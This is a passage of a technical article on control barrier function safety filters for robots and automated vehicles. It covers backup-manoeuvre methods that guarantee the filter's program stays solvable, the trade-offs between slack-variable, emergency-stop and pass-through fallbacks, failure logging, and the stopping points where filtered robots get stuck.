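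In a narrower wedge, the two directions are more than 90 degrees apart and the theorem does not apply. Breeden and Panagou give an algorithm for such cases that searches the states where the boundaries of two or more barriers meet. It groups the states without a solution, adds a barrier that excludes one of the groups, and repeats the search. In the wedge, the added barrier is a third wall across the tip. The guarantee holds only if the algorithm finishes with some safe states left. Because the search covers only boundaries, the filter must also be free to raise the barrier gains away from them.

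One test of the algorithm used a rotating body that must never point a sensitive instrument in either of two directions. The forbidden cones around these directions overlapped, and the program had no solution in two groups of states near the overlap. The algorithm added two more cones to exclude those states. This took 1,052 seconds, while a search with samples ten times coarser took 0.30 seconds. Coarse sampling is reliable only if each barrier has extra margin, and that margin makes the filter more conservative.

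This approach suits hazards that the designer knows in advance, but in traffic the cars around a vehicle change every few seconds. When one car is ahead and another is closing in from behind, one barrier requires the vehicle to brake while the other requires it to accelerate, so the non-interference condition fails even in ordinary driving.

### Keeping a backup manoeuvre available

A third approach relies on a manoeuvre known to end safely, such as braking to a stop. If the filter permits only actions after which the manoeuvre would still work, the manoeuvre is always permitted, so the filter always has at least one action available.

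Several kinds of filter guarantee feasibility in advance by keeping a safe fallback available. In model predictive shielding, the robot executes the nominal action if the backup policy could still keep it safe afterwards, and otherwise executes the backup. A predictive safety filter plans a sequence of inputs at each step that leads to a set of states known to be safe, rather than relying on a fixed manoeuvre. If it finds no new plan, the robot can continue with the old one. Planning future inputs takes more computation than choosing only the present one.

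Backup CBFs keep the manoeuvre fixed and impose barrier conditions along its predicted path, so the filter can still choose the acceptable action nearest to the nominal one. All these filters reject some safe actions, because they treat a state as safe only if their own manoeuvre or plan works from it. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis avoids this and gives the least restrictive filter possible, but the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as Xu and colleagues note, so it cannot be used for a road with many vehicles.

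### The Backup-Horizon CBF

Xu and colleagues designed the Backup-Horizon CBF for vehicles that follow known routes. Each vehicle is a rectangle that must keep 10 centimetres from other vehicles and 2 centimetres from the edges of its lane. The filter runs every 0.1 seconds and works in five steps.

1. **Backup policy.** Every vehicle brakes as hard as it can until it stands still, while steering along the centreline of its route. This respects the limits on braking and steering, and each vehicle's manoeuvre depends only on its own state and route.

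2. **Stopping horizon.** The filter predicts this manoeuvre until all vehicles have stopped. With a sampling period $\Delta t$ and maximum braking $a_{\text{brake}}$, it is enough to predict

$$N = \left\lceil \frac{v}{a_{\text{brake}}\,\Delta t} \right\rceil + 2$$

steps for the vehicle that needs the longest to stop. At 15 m/s with brakes of 6 m/s², that is 27 steps, or 2.7 seconds. Ordinary backup CBFs use a fixed horizon and require the prediction to end in a safe set that the designer has to construct. Here the safe set consists of vehicles standing still with enough clearance.

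3. **Backup value.** For each constraint, let $\bar h_t$ be the margin $t$ steps ahead if every vehicle starts to brake now. The backup value is the smallest of these margins:

$$B(x_k) = \min_{1 \le t \le N} \bar h_t.$$

4. **Decay condition.** Let $h_t(u)$ be the margin $t$ steps ahead if the vehicles apply the input $u$ for one step and brake afterwards. The filter requires

$$h_t(u) \ge (1-\lambda)\,B(x_k), \qquad t = 2, \dots, N,$$

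for every constraint, where $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. The condition starts at $t = 2$ because the next position already follows from the current speed. It is equivalent to $B(x_{k+1}) \ge (1-\lambda)B(x_k)$, so the backup value may shrink by at most the fraction $\lambda$ in each step.

5. **Choice of action.** Among the inputs that meet these conditions, the filter selects the one closest to the nominal action.

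To prove feasibility, suppose that every backup value is nonnegative. If all vehicles apply the backup now, then $h_t(u)$ equals $\bar h_t$, which is at least $B(x_k)$ and hence at least $(1-\lambda)B(x_k)$. The backup therefore satisfies every constraint at once, so the constraints cannot contradict one another. Any permitted input keeps the next backup values nonnegative, so the argument repeats at the next step. The next position is also safe, because its margin is one of those in the minimum.

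The braking car shows how this condition differs from one based only on the next step. In this discrete-time model, stopping from 15 m/s takes 19.5 metres, slightly more than in continuous time. If the car first detects the obstacle at 24.5 metres, its backup value is 5 metres. Suppose $\lambda = 0.5$ and the policy keeps requesting a constant speed. The filter leaves the first two actions unchanged, then requires braking at 2, 3.9, 5.0 and 5.5 m/s², approaching but not exceeding the limit of 6. From the same starting point, the high-order condition with $\alpha = 1$ became infeasible in under 0.2 seconds. If the obstacle first appears at 20 metres, the new condition requires braking at 5 m/s², whereas the high-order condition required an impossible 10 m/s².

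The guarantee holds only for the discretized vehicle model at the sampling instants, and it assumes that the car can brake as hard as the model predicts. On a slippery road where the car can brake at only 3 m/s², stopping from 15 m/s takes 37.5 metres, and a prediction based on 6 m/s² would certify states from which the car cannot stop in time. A designer can use the lower braking limit in the model, but then the filter also intervenes earlier on dry roads.

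The proof also needs the backup values to be nonnegative at the start. Xu and colleagues assume that they are, and that they stay nonnegative when a new vehicle appears. A car that emerges from behind a building may violate the second assumption. The collision may then be unavoidable under any filter, but a negative backup value shows only that braking along the route fails, and the vehicle might still have avoided the collision by swerving.

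### How each vehicle checks its own share

The decay condition for two vehicles involves both of their inputs, but neither vehicle has access to the other's upcoming input. Xu and colleagues therefore split the condition into two that the vehicles can check separately.

At every step, each vehicle broadcasts its state and route. Both vehicles in a pair use these data to compute the same two braking predictions. For each future step, they find the gap between the two predicted rectangles and the direction in which to measure it. They must keep the 10-centimetre clearance plus $(1-\lambda)B$ of this gap. The rest is a budget they can spend on deviating from their braking predictions towards each other.

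Suppose the two predicted stops leave a gap of 2.1 metres at their closest. The backup value is then 2 metres, and with $\lambda = 0.5$ the budget at that step is 1 metre. The follower receives the larger share because it has more use for it. If its centre is 20 metres behind the leader's, it receives about 84 centimetres and the leader 16. As long as both vehicles stay within their shares, they keep the required gap, whatever else either one does. A vehicle that simply brakes uses none of its share, so each vehicle's own program always has a solution.

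The split rules out some safe combinations, such as one vehicle using more than its share while the other uses less. It also depends on communication without loss or delay, because the two shares add up to the budget only if both vehicles work from the same data.

The margins are nonlinear in the inputs, so the resulting problem is not a quadratic program. The filter finds a candidate input by solving an approximate quadratic program with slack variables, then checks it against the exact conditions without slack. If the check fails, the filter tries up to three corrections. If these also fail, the vehicle applies the backup, which passes the check by the argument above. An emergency stop without such a proof has no comparable guarantee.

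### Tests against other filters

Xu and colleagues tested the filter on ten policies that they had stopped training early so that the policies would drive fast and collide often. The simulations used maps of two sites in Aachen, a roundabout with 16 vehicles and an intersection with 12. Each policy drove three times on the map it had trained on and three times on the other, which gave 60 runs per filter, each lasting one simulated minute. All filters used the same solver and braking fallback, and Xu and colleagues tuned the parameters of each filter.

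| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs in which the braking guarantee lapsed | Fallbacks per 1,000 vehicle-steps | Vehicles reaching their goal per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 of 60 | – | 0.87 |
| One-step condition with the same geometry | 0.61 | 60 of 60 | – | 0.91 |
| Best one-step filter from earlier work | 0.25 | 60 of 60 | – | 1.12 |
| Backup CBF with a fixed horizon | 0 | 14 of 60 | 3.3 | 1.19 |
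| Backup horizon with an equal split | 0 | 4 of 60 | 4.7 | 1.21 |
| Model predictive shielding | 0 | 0 of 60 | 65.7 | 1.18 |
| Backup-Horizon CBF, centralized | 0 | 0 of 60 | 7.4 | 1.21 |
| Backup-Horizon CBF | 0 | 0 of 60 | 3.3 | 1.20 |

The results support the case against filters that can become infeasible. Every collision under a one-step filter followed a step in which the quadratic program had no solution, and these filters needed slack in 18 to 59% of steps. The cause was the short lookahead rather than crude geometry, since the one-step condition led to collisions even with exact vehicle shapes, while a version of the new filter with approximate shapes had none.

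The collision counts do not distinguish the backup-based methods. The fixed-horizon backup CBF lost its guarantee in 14 runs, but no collision followed. With the equal split, each vehicle keeps clear of the other's braking prediction, but this does not bound the distance between them when both depart from their predictions at once. This weakness appeared in four runs, also without a collision. Model predictive shielding kept its guarantee throughout but switched to full braking about 20 times as often as the Backup-Horizon CBF, with almost the same throughput.

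Guaranteed feasibility did not slow traffic in these tests. More vehicles reached their goals with the filter than without it, because fewer crashed on the way. The very cautious setting $\lambda = 0.1$ did reduce throughput, from 1.20 to 1.02 vehicles per second, although no collisions occurred with the filter at any of the four values of $\lambda$ that Xu and colleagues tried, from 0.1 to 1.

The filter was also fast enough, taking 12.6 milliseconds per step, assuming that each vehicle has its own processor. In a separate test on the roundabout with up to 50 vehicles, its average time stayed at or below 8 milliseconds. The centralized version took longer than the 100 milliseconds between steps with 20 or more vehicles.

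The simulator used the same equations of motion as the filter, and it placed new vehicles only where a collision was still avoidable. The absence of collisions therefore follows from the theorem, and the tests provide little evidence of how the filter would handle worn brakes, lost messages or starting positions from which a collision is unavoidable. They are mainly useful for measuring the guarantee's drawbacks when its assumptions hold.

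### Comparison with recorded traffic

To compare the simulated driving with human driving, Xu and colleagues used drone recordings of the same roundabout. They selected 112 periods when only cars and vans were on the road, during which 1,264 vehicles drove a total of 115 kilometres. They replaced every recorded vehicle with a simulated one that entered at the same time and in the same state, and followed the same route. Ten policies drove these vehicles with the filter active, as it had been during their further training.

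No vehicle collided or touched a lane boundary, and the guarantee held at every step. Median travel time fell 14%, from 12.0 to 10.3 seconds. Of the simulated vehicles, 2.0% stopped before entering the roundabout, compared with 13.8% of the human drivers. The ride was rougher, with a median jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) of 3.66 m/s³ compared with 0.94.

About 90% of the time saved came before the merge. Human drivers had an even chance of entering ahead of a circulating vehicle when it was 3.89 seconds away, compared with 1.39 seconds for the policies. The filter has no right-of-way rule, so a policy may enter whenever the filter can certify the gap, even if the circulating vehicle then has to brake. In one case, that vehicle slowed from 8.8 to about 3 m/s to let the other in. The vehicles can use such small gaps because each has access to the others' states and routes, which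 human drivers have to guess.

The 14% therefore comes from comparing human traffic with a roundabout where every vehicle is connected and cooperative, and does not show that a filtered vehicle would be faster or safer among human drivers. Xu and colleagues excluded pedestrians and cyclists, who would not cooperate with the filter, and left mixed traffic and tests on real vehicles to future work.

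### Enlarging the certified region

A backup-based filter can also be so conservative that the robot never reaches its goal. An ordinary backup CBF accepts a state only if the backup controller reaches a known safe set within the prediction horizon. A short horizon therefore restricts the robot to a small region, and extending it takes more computation.

Uzun and Daş (2026), in *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion*, enlarge the region while the robot runs. Their method follows the backup's predicted path beyond the horizon and covers it with a chain of balls, each a small set of states around a point on the path. Before storing a chain, it checks that every ball lies in the safe set, that the backup carries each ball into the next without leaving the chain, and that the last ball lies inside the original safe set or a ball stored earlier. A prediction may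 then end in any stored ball, because the backup is already proven to reach safety from there.

In one simulation, a quadrotor starts at a height of 11 metres and must descend into a slot one metre wide. Its backup manoeuvre is to fly to a height of 12 metres and hover. The ordinary backup CBF stopped the descent at 8.64 metres with a 5-second horizon and at 5.04 metres with a 7.5-second horizon. It needed a 10-second horizon to let the quadrotor reach the goal. The version with stored balls reached the goal with a 5-second horizon, after three additions had lowered the boundary of the certified region for a quadrotor at rest to 5.33, 2.36 and then −0.49 metres.

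The 6,229 stored balls saved a modest amount of computation. They added at most 0.5 milliseconds to each step, while doubling the horizon added 1.3 milliseconds to the median prediction time. The safety proof applies in continuous time, but the simulation checked the predicted path every 20 milliseconds and held each input constant in between.

Uzun and Daş also construct their quadratic program so that the backup input satisfies the constraints at every state, including states outside the certified region. The safety proof does not apply outside that region, so the robot must still start inside it.

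Their method still relies on a single backup controller. They also list designs that combine several, including one that uses multiple backup policies with a state-dependent horizon. The feasibility argument still holds if the filter accepts an action whenever at least one backup would work afterwards, since that backup remains available at the next step. A car too close to an obstacle to stop could then count as safe if it can still change lanes. But the filter has to predict every manoeuvre in its library, and the designer has to prove that each one ends safely.

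## The case for a fallback, and who controls the robot when it acts

Guaranteeing feasibility requires an accurate model, a manoeuvre that provably ends safely, and a start inside the certified region. Real systems often lack at least one of these. The argument for a fallback is that the designer should expect the program to fail occasionally and decide beforehand what the robot will do when it does. The filter can relax the barrier condition with a penalized slack variable, command an emergency stop, continue the last plan that passed its checks, or send the nominal action to the motors unfiltered. These options differ greatly in how much control they leave to the policy.

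### Why a proof is often missing

*From Vertices to Convex Hulls* (2026) points out that certifying a whole region is harder than checking a single state. A robot can run the single-state check at every step, but by the time the check fails, the robot is already in the bad state.

Backup CBFs avoid the region-wide check by predicting a manoeuvre, which takes computing power. According to *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025), the number of differential equations to integrate grows with the square of the number of state variables. A quadrotor model with 12 states needs 12 equations for the predicted path and 144 more for how that path depends on the current state. Onboard computers may be too slow for this on complex vehicles, so much aerospace work uses plain CBFs. The paper also describes safe blending, which mixes the nominal and backup commands through a smooth function.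 Blending still needs a backup controller, but it has no solver that could fail.

Learned barriers reduce computation but do not prove that the robot will stay safe. Derajić trains networks offline because exact reachability analysis is too slow to repeat for every newly observed environment. Each network learns only a nonnegative correction, which the filter subtracts from a directly computed quantity such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The predicted safe set therefore cannot overlap an obstacle that the robot has represented, even if the network is badly wrong. But if the correction is too small, the set still contains states from which the robot cannot stop in time.

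JuliaHub's *Safety Filters and Control Barrier Functions*, written for users of a control-design toolkit, warns that aggressive tuning may make the optimization problem infeasible. If actuator limits cause problems, it recommends a controller that plans ahead or a barrier built around a recovery procedure. Even a filter with a proof needs a way to respond when the system is outside its certified region, as can happen when a car emerges from behind a building.

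### Relaxing the condition with a slack variable

Suppose the braking car has 10 metres of free distance, travels at 15 m/s and uses $\alpha = 2$, while the policy requests an acceleration of +3 m/s². The high-order condition requires

$$u \le \alpha^2 h - 2\alpha v = 40 - 60 = -20,$$

but the brakes can deliver only −6 m/s². A slack variable $\delta$ gives the program a solution again:

$$\min_{u,\,\delta}\ \tfrac12 (u-3)^2 + \tfrac{\kappa}{2}\,\delta^2 \qquad \text{subject to}\quad u \le -20 + \delta,\quad -6 \le u \le 3.$$

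Leaving the input limits aside for a moment, the slack equals the violation, $\delta = u + 20$. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero then gives

$$u = \frac{3 - 20\kappa}{1+\kappa} = \frac{1}{1+\kappa}\,(3) + \frac{\kappa}{1+\kappa}\,(-20).$$

The command is a weighted average of the policy's output and the acceleration the condition requires. With $\kappa = 0.1$, the policy's output has 91% of the weight and the command is about +0.9 m/s², so the car speeds up towards the obstacle while the solver reports success. At $\kappa = 0.15$ the car coasts. The average does not reach −6 m/s² until $\kappa = 9/14$, or about 0.64. Above that value, the limit holds the command at full braking.

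A designer who does not calculate this average may not know how much control the policy keeps. The solver status does not indicate this, because the relaxed program is feasible at every state.

### Inputs that the constraint does not touch

With several inputs, write the violated condition as $a^\top u \ge b$. Without input limits, the relaxed program returns

$$u^* = u_{\text{nom}} + \frac{\kappa\,(b - a^\top u_{\text{nom}})}{1 + \kappa\|a\|^2}\; a.$$

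The whole correction points along $a$, so any part of the nominal action perpendicular to $a$ passes through unchanged, however large $\kappa$ is. If the policy commands both acceleration and steering but the condition involves only acceleration, the car brakes as hard as it can while the policy steers.

This can help or harm. At 10 metres the car can no longer stop in time, so swerving may be the only way to avoid the obstacle, and the braking condition allows it. But the condition also allows a swerve into the next lane, unless another constraint covers that lane.

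The separation is exact only if the limits on braking and steering are independent, but tyres share their grip between the two. If the limit applies to total acceleration, full braking leaves no grip for cornering, and a large $\kappa$ takes the steering away from the policy as well.

With the same weight, the policy's share of the command along $a$ can change from state to state, because it equals $1/(1+\kappa\|a\|^2)$. Many obstacle barriers use the squared distance to the obstacle's centre, and when the input is acceleration, $\|a\|$ is twice the distance itself. With $\kappa = 0.1$, the policy's share is 9% at 5 metres from the centre and 49% at 1.6 metres. The policy therefore gains control as the robot gets closer, the reverse of what a designer would want. Dividing the condition by $\|a\|$ before adding the slack removes this effect.

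### Why a quadratic penalty leaves some violation

A quadratic penalty allows violations even where the original program has a solution. Suppose the car is stopped at the edge of the clearance, so $h = 0$ and $v = 0$. The condition is then $u \le 0$, which the car can satisfy. If the policy requests +3 m/s², the relaxed program returns $3/(1+\kappa)$, which is positive and therefore violates the condition for every finite $\kappa$.

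The reason is the shape of the penalty. The slope of $\tfrac{\kappa}{2}\delta^2$ is zero at $\delta = 0$, so the first small violation costs almost nothing, while moving towards the nominal action improves the objective immediately. The car creeps forward until the growing penalty balances the request, at a depth of

$$\frac{3}{\kappa\alpha^2}$$

inside the clearance. With $\alpha = 2$ that is 7.5 millimetres for $\kappa = 100$ and 7.5 metres for $\kappa = 0.1$.

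The slope of a linear penalty $\rho\delta$, with $\delta \ge 0$, does not vanish at $\delta = 0$, so the penalty leaves no violation in a feasible program if $\rho$ is at least as large as the constraint's multiplier $\lambda$ in the hard program. For the standing car, $\rho = 3$ is enough. In the infeasible case at 10 metres, $\rho = 9$ produces full braking. It is difficult to find a $\rho$ large enough for every state and every request the policy might make.

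Another option is to add slack only when the hard program is infeasible. *Geometric Acceleration Obstacles* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a robot among moving obstacles. Its constraints come from collision geometry rather than barrier functions, but they are linear in the acceleration and lead to the same kind of quadratic program. If that program has no solution, the robot solves a second one with a separate, quadratically penalized slack variable for each obstacle.

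This confines the violations to states where the hard program is infeasible, but the command can then jump if the weight $\kappa$ is low. When the car's program first becomes infeasible, the hard command has just reached −6 m/s². The relaxed command is then +2.2 m/s² for $\kappa = 0.1$ and −5.9 m/s² for $\kappa = 100$. Gao and colleagues specify very large weights.

In their simulations with obstacles that ignored the robot, the method's success rate was 99% with 10 obstacles and 96% with 30. The success rate of a predictive controller with barrier conditions fell from 100% to 85%. The comparison supports the method as a whole, but it doesn't show how much of the result is due to the relaxed program and how much to the geometry.

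### The slack that no penalty can remove

In the case at 10 metres, the slack cannot fall below 14 m/s², the required 20 minus the available 6, and raising $\kappa$ beyond 0.64 has no effect.

*A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou, 2026) derives a general form of this result for robots that cross a shared zone. Each robot drives along a straight corridor and controls only its acceleration. The zone's radius is a stopping distance plus a margin, and at most one robot may be inside at a time. A central computer solves one quadratic program for all robots, with a quadratic penalty of weight $p$ on the slack in the barrier condition.

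They compute the slack that would still be necessary if every robot braked fully. Let $\delta_r$ be the largest such value over the states considered. The largest slack that the program can actually return, $\delta_m$, then satisfies

$$\delta_m \le \sqrt{\delta_r^2 + \frac{2B}{p}},$$

where $B$ bounds the extra cost of full braking in the rest of the objective. As $p$ grows, the bound falls to $\delta_r$ and no further. The same calculation for the car at 10 metres gives $B = 40.5$, and with $\kappa = 10$ the bound is 14.3.

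Slack can also be needed when all robots are at rest, because the input coefficient in this formulation is proportional to speed and is therefore zero. If the robots are slightly inside the enlarged margin, the condition requires $h$ to increase, but no acceleration can change the rate of change of $h$ at that instant.

Rostomyan and colleagues do not leave the violation uncompensated. The program enforces a larger margin $d_0$ than the required margin $\tilde d$, chosen so that

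$$d_0^2 \ge \tilde d^{\,2} + \frac{\delta_m}{\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is the barrier gain. The robots may then violate the stricter condition by up to $\delta_m$ and still keep the margin that matters. This recovers a safety guarantee for a program with slack, provided that the designer can bound the slack offline. It also takes space. In the simulations, two robots with a radius of 1 metre used $d_0 = 4$ metres, whereas corridors that cross at right angles require only that $\tilde d$ exceed about 1.4 metres.

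### Emergency stops

An emergency stop takes full control of the acceleration from the policy and needs no solver. The robots of Wang and colleagues follow such a rule, but Rostomyan and colleagues object that it may cause deadlock.

The filter has already checked that the certified braking backups described earlier will succeed, but it has not checked an uncertified stop. A stop triggered by infeasibility may come too late. From 10 metres, the car enters the clearance at 10.2 m/s even under full braking. Stopping is still sensible for a lone ground vehicle with stationary obstacles ahead, because braking always lowers the impact speed.

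For other machines, stopping can be dangerous. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes an F-16 whose student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn at more than 400 knots. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. An F-16 cannot stop in the air, so its fallback must be a recovery manoeuvre, such as levelling the wings and climbing. A quadrotor can hover, but only if the fallback keeps its rotors running.

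Other traffic can also make a stop unsafe. Suppose a second car follows at the same 15 m/s, has the same brakes and reacts one second after the first begins to brake. It needs 15 metres more road to stop, so if the gap is only 10 metres, it hits the car in front. The robot between the wall and the approaching cart cannot safely stop either.

A vehicle that stops in a crossing obstructs everyone else. Rostomyan and colleagues simulated a robot that developed a fault 10 metres before the crossing and braked fully. The other robot, which had been giving way, then went first. If the faulty robot stops inside the crossing, the other waits at the boundary. Both outcomes are safe, but the second blocks the crossing until someone removes the faulty robot.

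### Continuing the last valid plan

A filter that plans ahead can keep following its previous plan when it finds no new one. The robot then carries out actions the filter already approved, and the policy's latest request has no effect. If the plan ends in a state where the robot can safely remain, the recursive feasibility argument applies here too. Otherwise, the robot may reach the end of the plan with no known safe way to continue.

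The public Python library *safe_control* contains a filter of this type called gatekeeper, which controls the direction of a robot's camera. It builds a candidate plan that follows the nominal controller for up to one second, then spends two seconds on a backup that turns the camera towards the direction of travel. The robot commits to this plan only if the point where its path leaves the mapped area comes into view before the robot is within braking distance of that point.

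The old plan remains valid only while the world matches the prediction. It can become unsafe if, for example, a pedestrian the prediction did not include steps out from behind a parked van. The robot's behavior also depends on implementation details. If the robot's planned path is shorter than the horizon, the gatekeeper code extends it with zero input and marks that choice as unfinished. For a robot controlled by acceleration, zero input means continuing at constant speed.

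### Returning control to the policy

The simplest fallback sends the motors the nominal action, clipped to their limits. This can be reasonable because the barrier condition can fail at states from which the robot could still avoid a collision. A competent policy may already be braking or swerving there, and overriding it with a crude stop could make a collision more likely.

The argument assumes that the policy accounts for the hazard. Rahmadiansah (2026), in *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits*, simulated the opposite case. A tracking controller followed a reference path that led through three obstacles, and a high-order CBF filter steered the quadrotor around them. When the program had no solution, the simulation applied the clipped nominal acceleration.

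With an acceleration limit of 0.75 m/s² or more, the program always had a solution and the quadrotor kept its required clearance. With a limit of 0.5 m/s², the program had no solution at 352 of about 2,200 recorded steps, and the smallest clearance was −1.415 metres, almost the same as the −1.421 metres with the nominal controller alone. The required clearance included the vehicle's radius and a safety margin, so the quadrotor's centre passed about 0.7 metres inside an obstacle.

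The failed run also had the smallest tracking error, 0.40 metres compared with 0.75 to 0.83 for the runs at other acceleration limits, because the quadrotor did not complete the detours. An evaluation based only on tracking would have ranked it first. Rahmadiansah states that the fallback carries no safety guarantee and that the study does not establish recursive feasibility. A policy trained to avoid obstacles might do better than this controller, but the filter would no longer be protecting the robot. A policy trained with this fallback might also learn to make the program fail.

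### What existing software does

Ready-made filters contain fallbacks that their users may not have chosen. MathWorks' *Control Barrier Function* documents a filter block for the Simulink simulation environment. When the original problem is infeasible, the block's output depends on whether the user has set it to ignore constraints or action bounds. The block outputs zero whenever it reports a negative status code. If the solver reaches its iteration limit, 200 by default, the block outputs an action that may be suboptimal.

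A zero output does not always stop the robot. If the control input is speed, the robot halts. If it is acceleration, the car coasts towards the obstacle at 15 m/s, and if it is rotor thrust, a quadrotor falls. The engineer has to know what a zero output does on the particular machine and add a different response downstream if necessary.

The *safe_control* library also offers an "optimal-decay" filter with guaranteed feasibility at each single state. Such a program can raise the barrier gain, at a penalty, when the original gain leaves no solution. For the car at 10 metres, with a factor $\omega$ on the final gain, the condition becomes

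$$u \le -30 + 10\,\omega.$$

At $\omega = 2.4$, full braking satisfies the constraint and the program has a solution, but the car still cannot stop in time. Like slack, the flexible gain lets the solver succeed without making the state safe.

### The same car under each fallback

The table compares the fallbacks in the 10-metre case and the earlier 20-metre case with $\alpha = 1$. In both cases, the car starts at 15 m/s, the policy keeps requesting +3 m/s², and the program has no solution at the start. The car can still stop from 20 metres.

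| Fallback | First command from 10 m | Speed on entering the clearance | First command from 20 m | Speed on entering the clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full braking until standstill | −6 m/s² | 10.2 m/s | −6 m/s² | stops 1.25 m short |
| Slack, very large κ | −6 m/s² | 10.2 m/s | −6 m/s² | 0.2 m/s |
| Slack, κ = 1 | −6 m/s² | 10.2 m/s | −3.5 m/s² | 5.9 m/s |
| Slack, κ = 0.1 | +0.9 m/s² | 14.4 m/s | +1.8 m/s² | 16.0 m/s |
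| Zero acceleration | 0 | 15 m/s | 0 | 15 m/s |
| Nominal action | +3 m/s² | 16.9 m/s | +3 m/s² | 18.6 m/s |

From 10 metres away, the car enters the clearance under every fallback, but it has 2.7 times as much kinetic energy on entry under the nominal action as under full braking. Following a previous plan would give the same result as full braking if the plan called for full braking from that moment.

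From 20 metres, the choice between a slack variable and an emergency stop determines whether the car violates the clearance. Even with a very large slack weight, the car enters the clearance by about 9 centimetres. It brakes fully at first, but after about 1.8 seconds the condition requires less than full braking, and the filter eases the brakes to get closer to the policy's request. An emergency stop avoids this if it continues to a standstill instead of returning control to the policy partway.

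### What failure logs could settle

Supporters of proving feasibility in advance and supporters of fallbacks agree that a filter offers no guarantee when its optimization problem has no solution, but they differ over which failures matter in practice. A proof rules out failures caused by the filter letting the robot drive into a bad state, but not those that begin with a late detection or with brakes weaker than the model assumes. In those cases, the fallback determines how bad the outcome is.

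Counting infeasible steps is not enough to tell whether a better filter could have prevented a failure. The one-step filters that Xu and colleagues tested often needed slack, but most of the steps that needed it did not lead to a collision. A useful log would record the state, the nominal and executed actions, the solver's status and the smallest slack that any admissible input could have achieved. It would also record whether the backup manoeuvre would still have worked when the program failed, and whether it would have worked one second earlier. A filter with a guarantee could probably have prevented the failure if the manoeuvre would have worked earlier and no new obstacle had appeared, but no filter could have prevented it if an obstacle first came into view too late for any manoeuvre to work.

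The log must also label outcomes correctly. *ParallelCBF* (Ma, Yang and Lu, 2026) presents a training framework whose filter returns a diagnostic flag and the value of each barrier along with the action. The first evaluation of a drone policy recorded a collision in every flight, but the stored barrier values showed that the drone had been about 141 metres from the nearest obstacle. The simulator had used the same flag for collisions and for leaving the arena. With separate labels, all 200 flights were classified as leaving the arena and none as collisions.

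Many installed filters may record none of this. In the MathWorks block, the output that reports the solver's status is switched off by default.

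## How filtered robots come to a standstill

Even when the filter's optimization problem has a solution at every step, the permitted action closest to the nominal one can be zero. The robot then stays where it is, so a policy that depends only on the current state outputs the same nominal action at the next step, and the filter reduces it to zero again.

### A disc in the way

Suppose a robot on a flat floor controls its velocity directly, and its goal is the origin. The policy requests $u_{\text{nom}} = -p$, where $p$ is the robot's position in metres, so it heads straight for the goal and slows down as it gets closer. A disc of radius 1 with its centre at $c = (3, 0)$ is in the way. With $h = \|p - c\|^2 - 1$, the barrier condition is

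$$2\,(p - c)^\top u \ge -\alpha(h).$$

At $(4, 0)$ the robot touches the side of the disc that faces away from the goal. The policy requests $(-4, 0)$. Since $h = 0$ and $p - c = (1, 0)$, the condition reads $2u_1 \ge 0$, and the nearest permitted velocity is zero. The KKT conditions give the multiplier:

$$(0, 0) = (-4, 0) + \lambda\,(2, 0), \qquad \lambda = 2.$$

The robot is at rest four metres from its goal, at an undesired equilibrium.

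Now move the robot slightly along the edge of the disc, to $(3 + \cos\theta,\ \sin\theta)$ with a small angle $\theta$. The filter removes the part of the request that points into the disc and leaves the part along the edge, which gives

$$\dot\theta = 3\sin\theta.$$

A small displacement therefore grows like $e^{3t}$. A robot that starts one millimetre off the axis slides round the disc and leaves it after about 2.6 seconds, at $\theta \approx 109.5°$, where the request no longer points into the disc.

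The equilibrium is a saddle because it attracts the robot along the axis and repels it sideways. Only robots that start exactly on the axis behind the disc end up there, and these starting points form a set of zero area. Sensor noise will normally push a real robot off the axis. Starting near the axis delays the robot only slightly, since a robot that starts a thousand times closer to it needs just 2.3 seconds more.

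### A flat face

Replace the disc by a block that covers $2 \le x \le 4$ and $-2 \le y \le 2$, with its corners rounded to a radius of half a metre, and let $h$ be the distance to the block. In front of the flat part of the face, $h = x - 4$, so the barrier condition limits only the velocity in the $x$ direction. The sideways part of the request passes through unchanged:

$$\dot y = -y.$$

The robot still comes to rest at $(4, 0)$, but the face now makes that point a stable equilibrium. If something pushes the robot 10 centimetres to the side, it returns to within 4 centimetres of the point after one second, so noise does not free it.

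The block also has a saddle on each of the two rounded corners facing the robot. The lines from the goal through these saddles enclose a wedge about 46 degrees wide, and every robot that starts in this wedge behind the block ends up at $(4, 0)$.

The disc and the block differ in how sharply their boundary curves. If the boundary near $(4, 0)$ is an arc of radius $R$, a small sideways displacement grows at the rate

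$$\frac{4}{R} - 1,$$

which is 3 for the disc and −1 for the flat face. It changes sign when $R$ equals the distance to the goal. To see why, draw a circle around the goal through the stopping point. If the obstacle curves away more sharply than this circle, sliding sideways brings the robot closer to the goal. If the obstacle is flatter, sliding takes the robot further away, and the policy pulls it back.

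Whether the robot gets trapped depends on the policy as well as the shape. Suppose the policy outputs $(-x, -\kappa y)$, which corrects sideways errors $\kappa$ times as strongly as forward ones. The rate at the disc is then $4 - \kappa$, so with $\kappa = 6$ even the disc traps the robot. A policy that steers the robot hard back to the centreline of its route could behave like this.

Both examples assume that the robot controls its velocity. A robot that controls its acceleration stops at the same points if the requested acceleration is $-k_p p - k_v \dot p$, with positive gains, and the filter uses a high-order condition. A small sideways displacement $y$ obeys $\ddot y = 3k_p y - k_v \dot y$ near the disc, where it grows, and $\ddot y = -k_p y - k_v \dot y$ at the flat face, where it dies out.

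### Where the stopping points lie

*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyses filters with one barrier function and no input limits, around a nominal controller that would reach the goal from anywhere on its own. It proves that every undesired equilibrium lies on the boundary of the safe set. At such an equilibrium the robot is stationary, so $\dot h = 0$. The filter must be acting, because the nominal controller alone would keep the robot moving. The barrier condition therefore holds with equality, $\dot h = -\alpha(h)$. Hence $\alpha(h) = 0$, so $h = 0$, which is the boundary of the safe set.

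For the filter used here, a boundary point is an undesired equilibrium exactly when

$$f(x) + g(x)\,u_{\text{nom}}(x) = -\lambda\, g(x)\, g(x)^\top \nabla h(x) \quad\text{for some } \lambda > 0.$$

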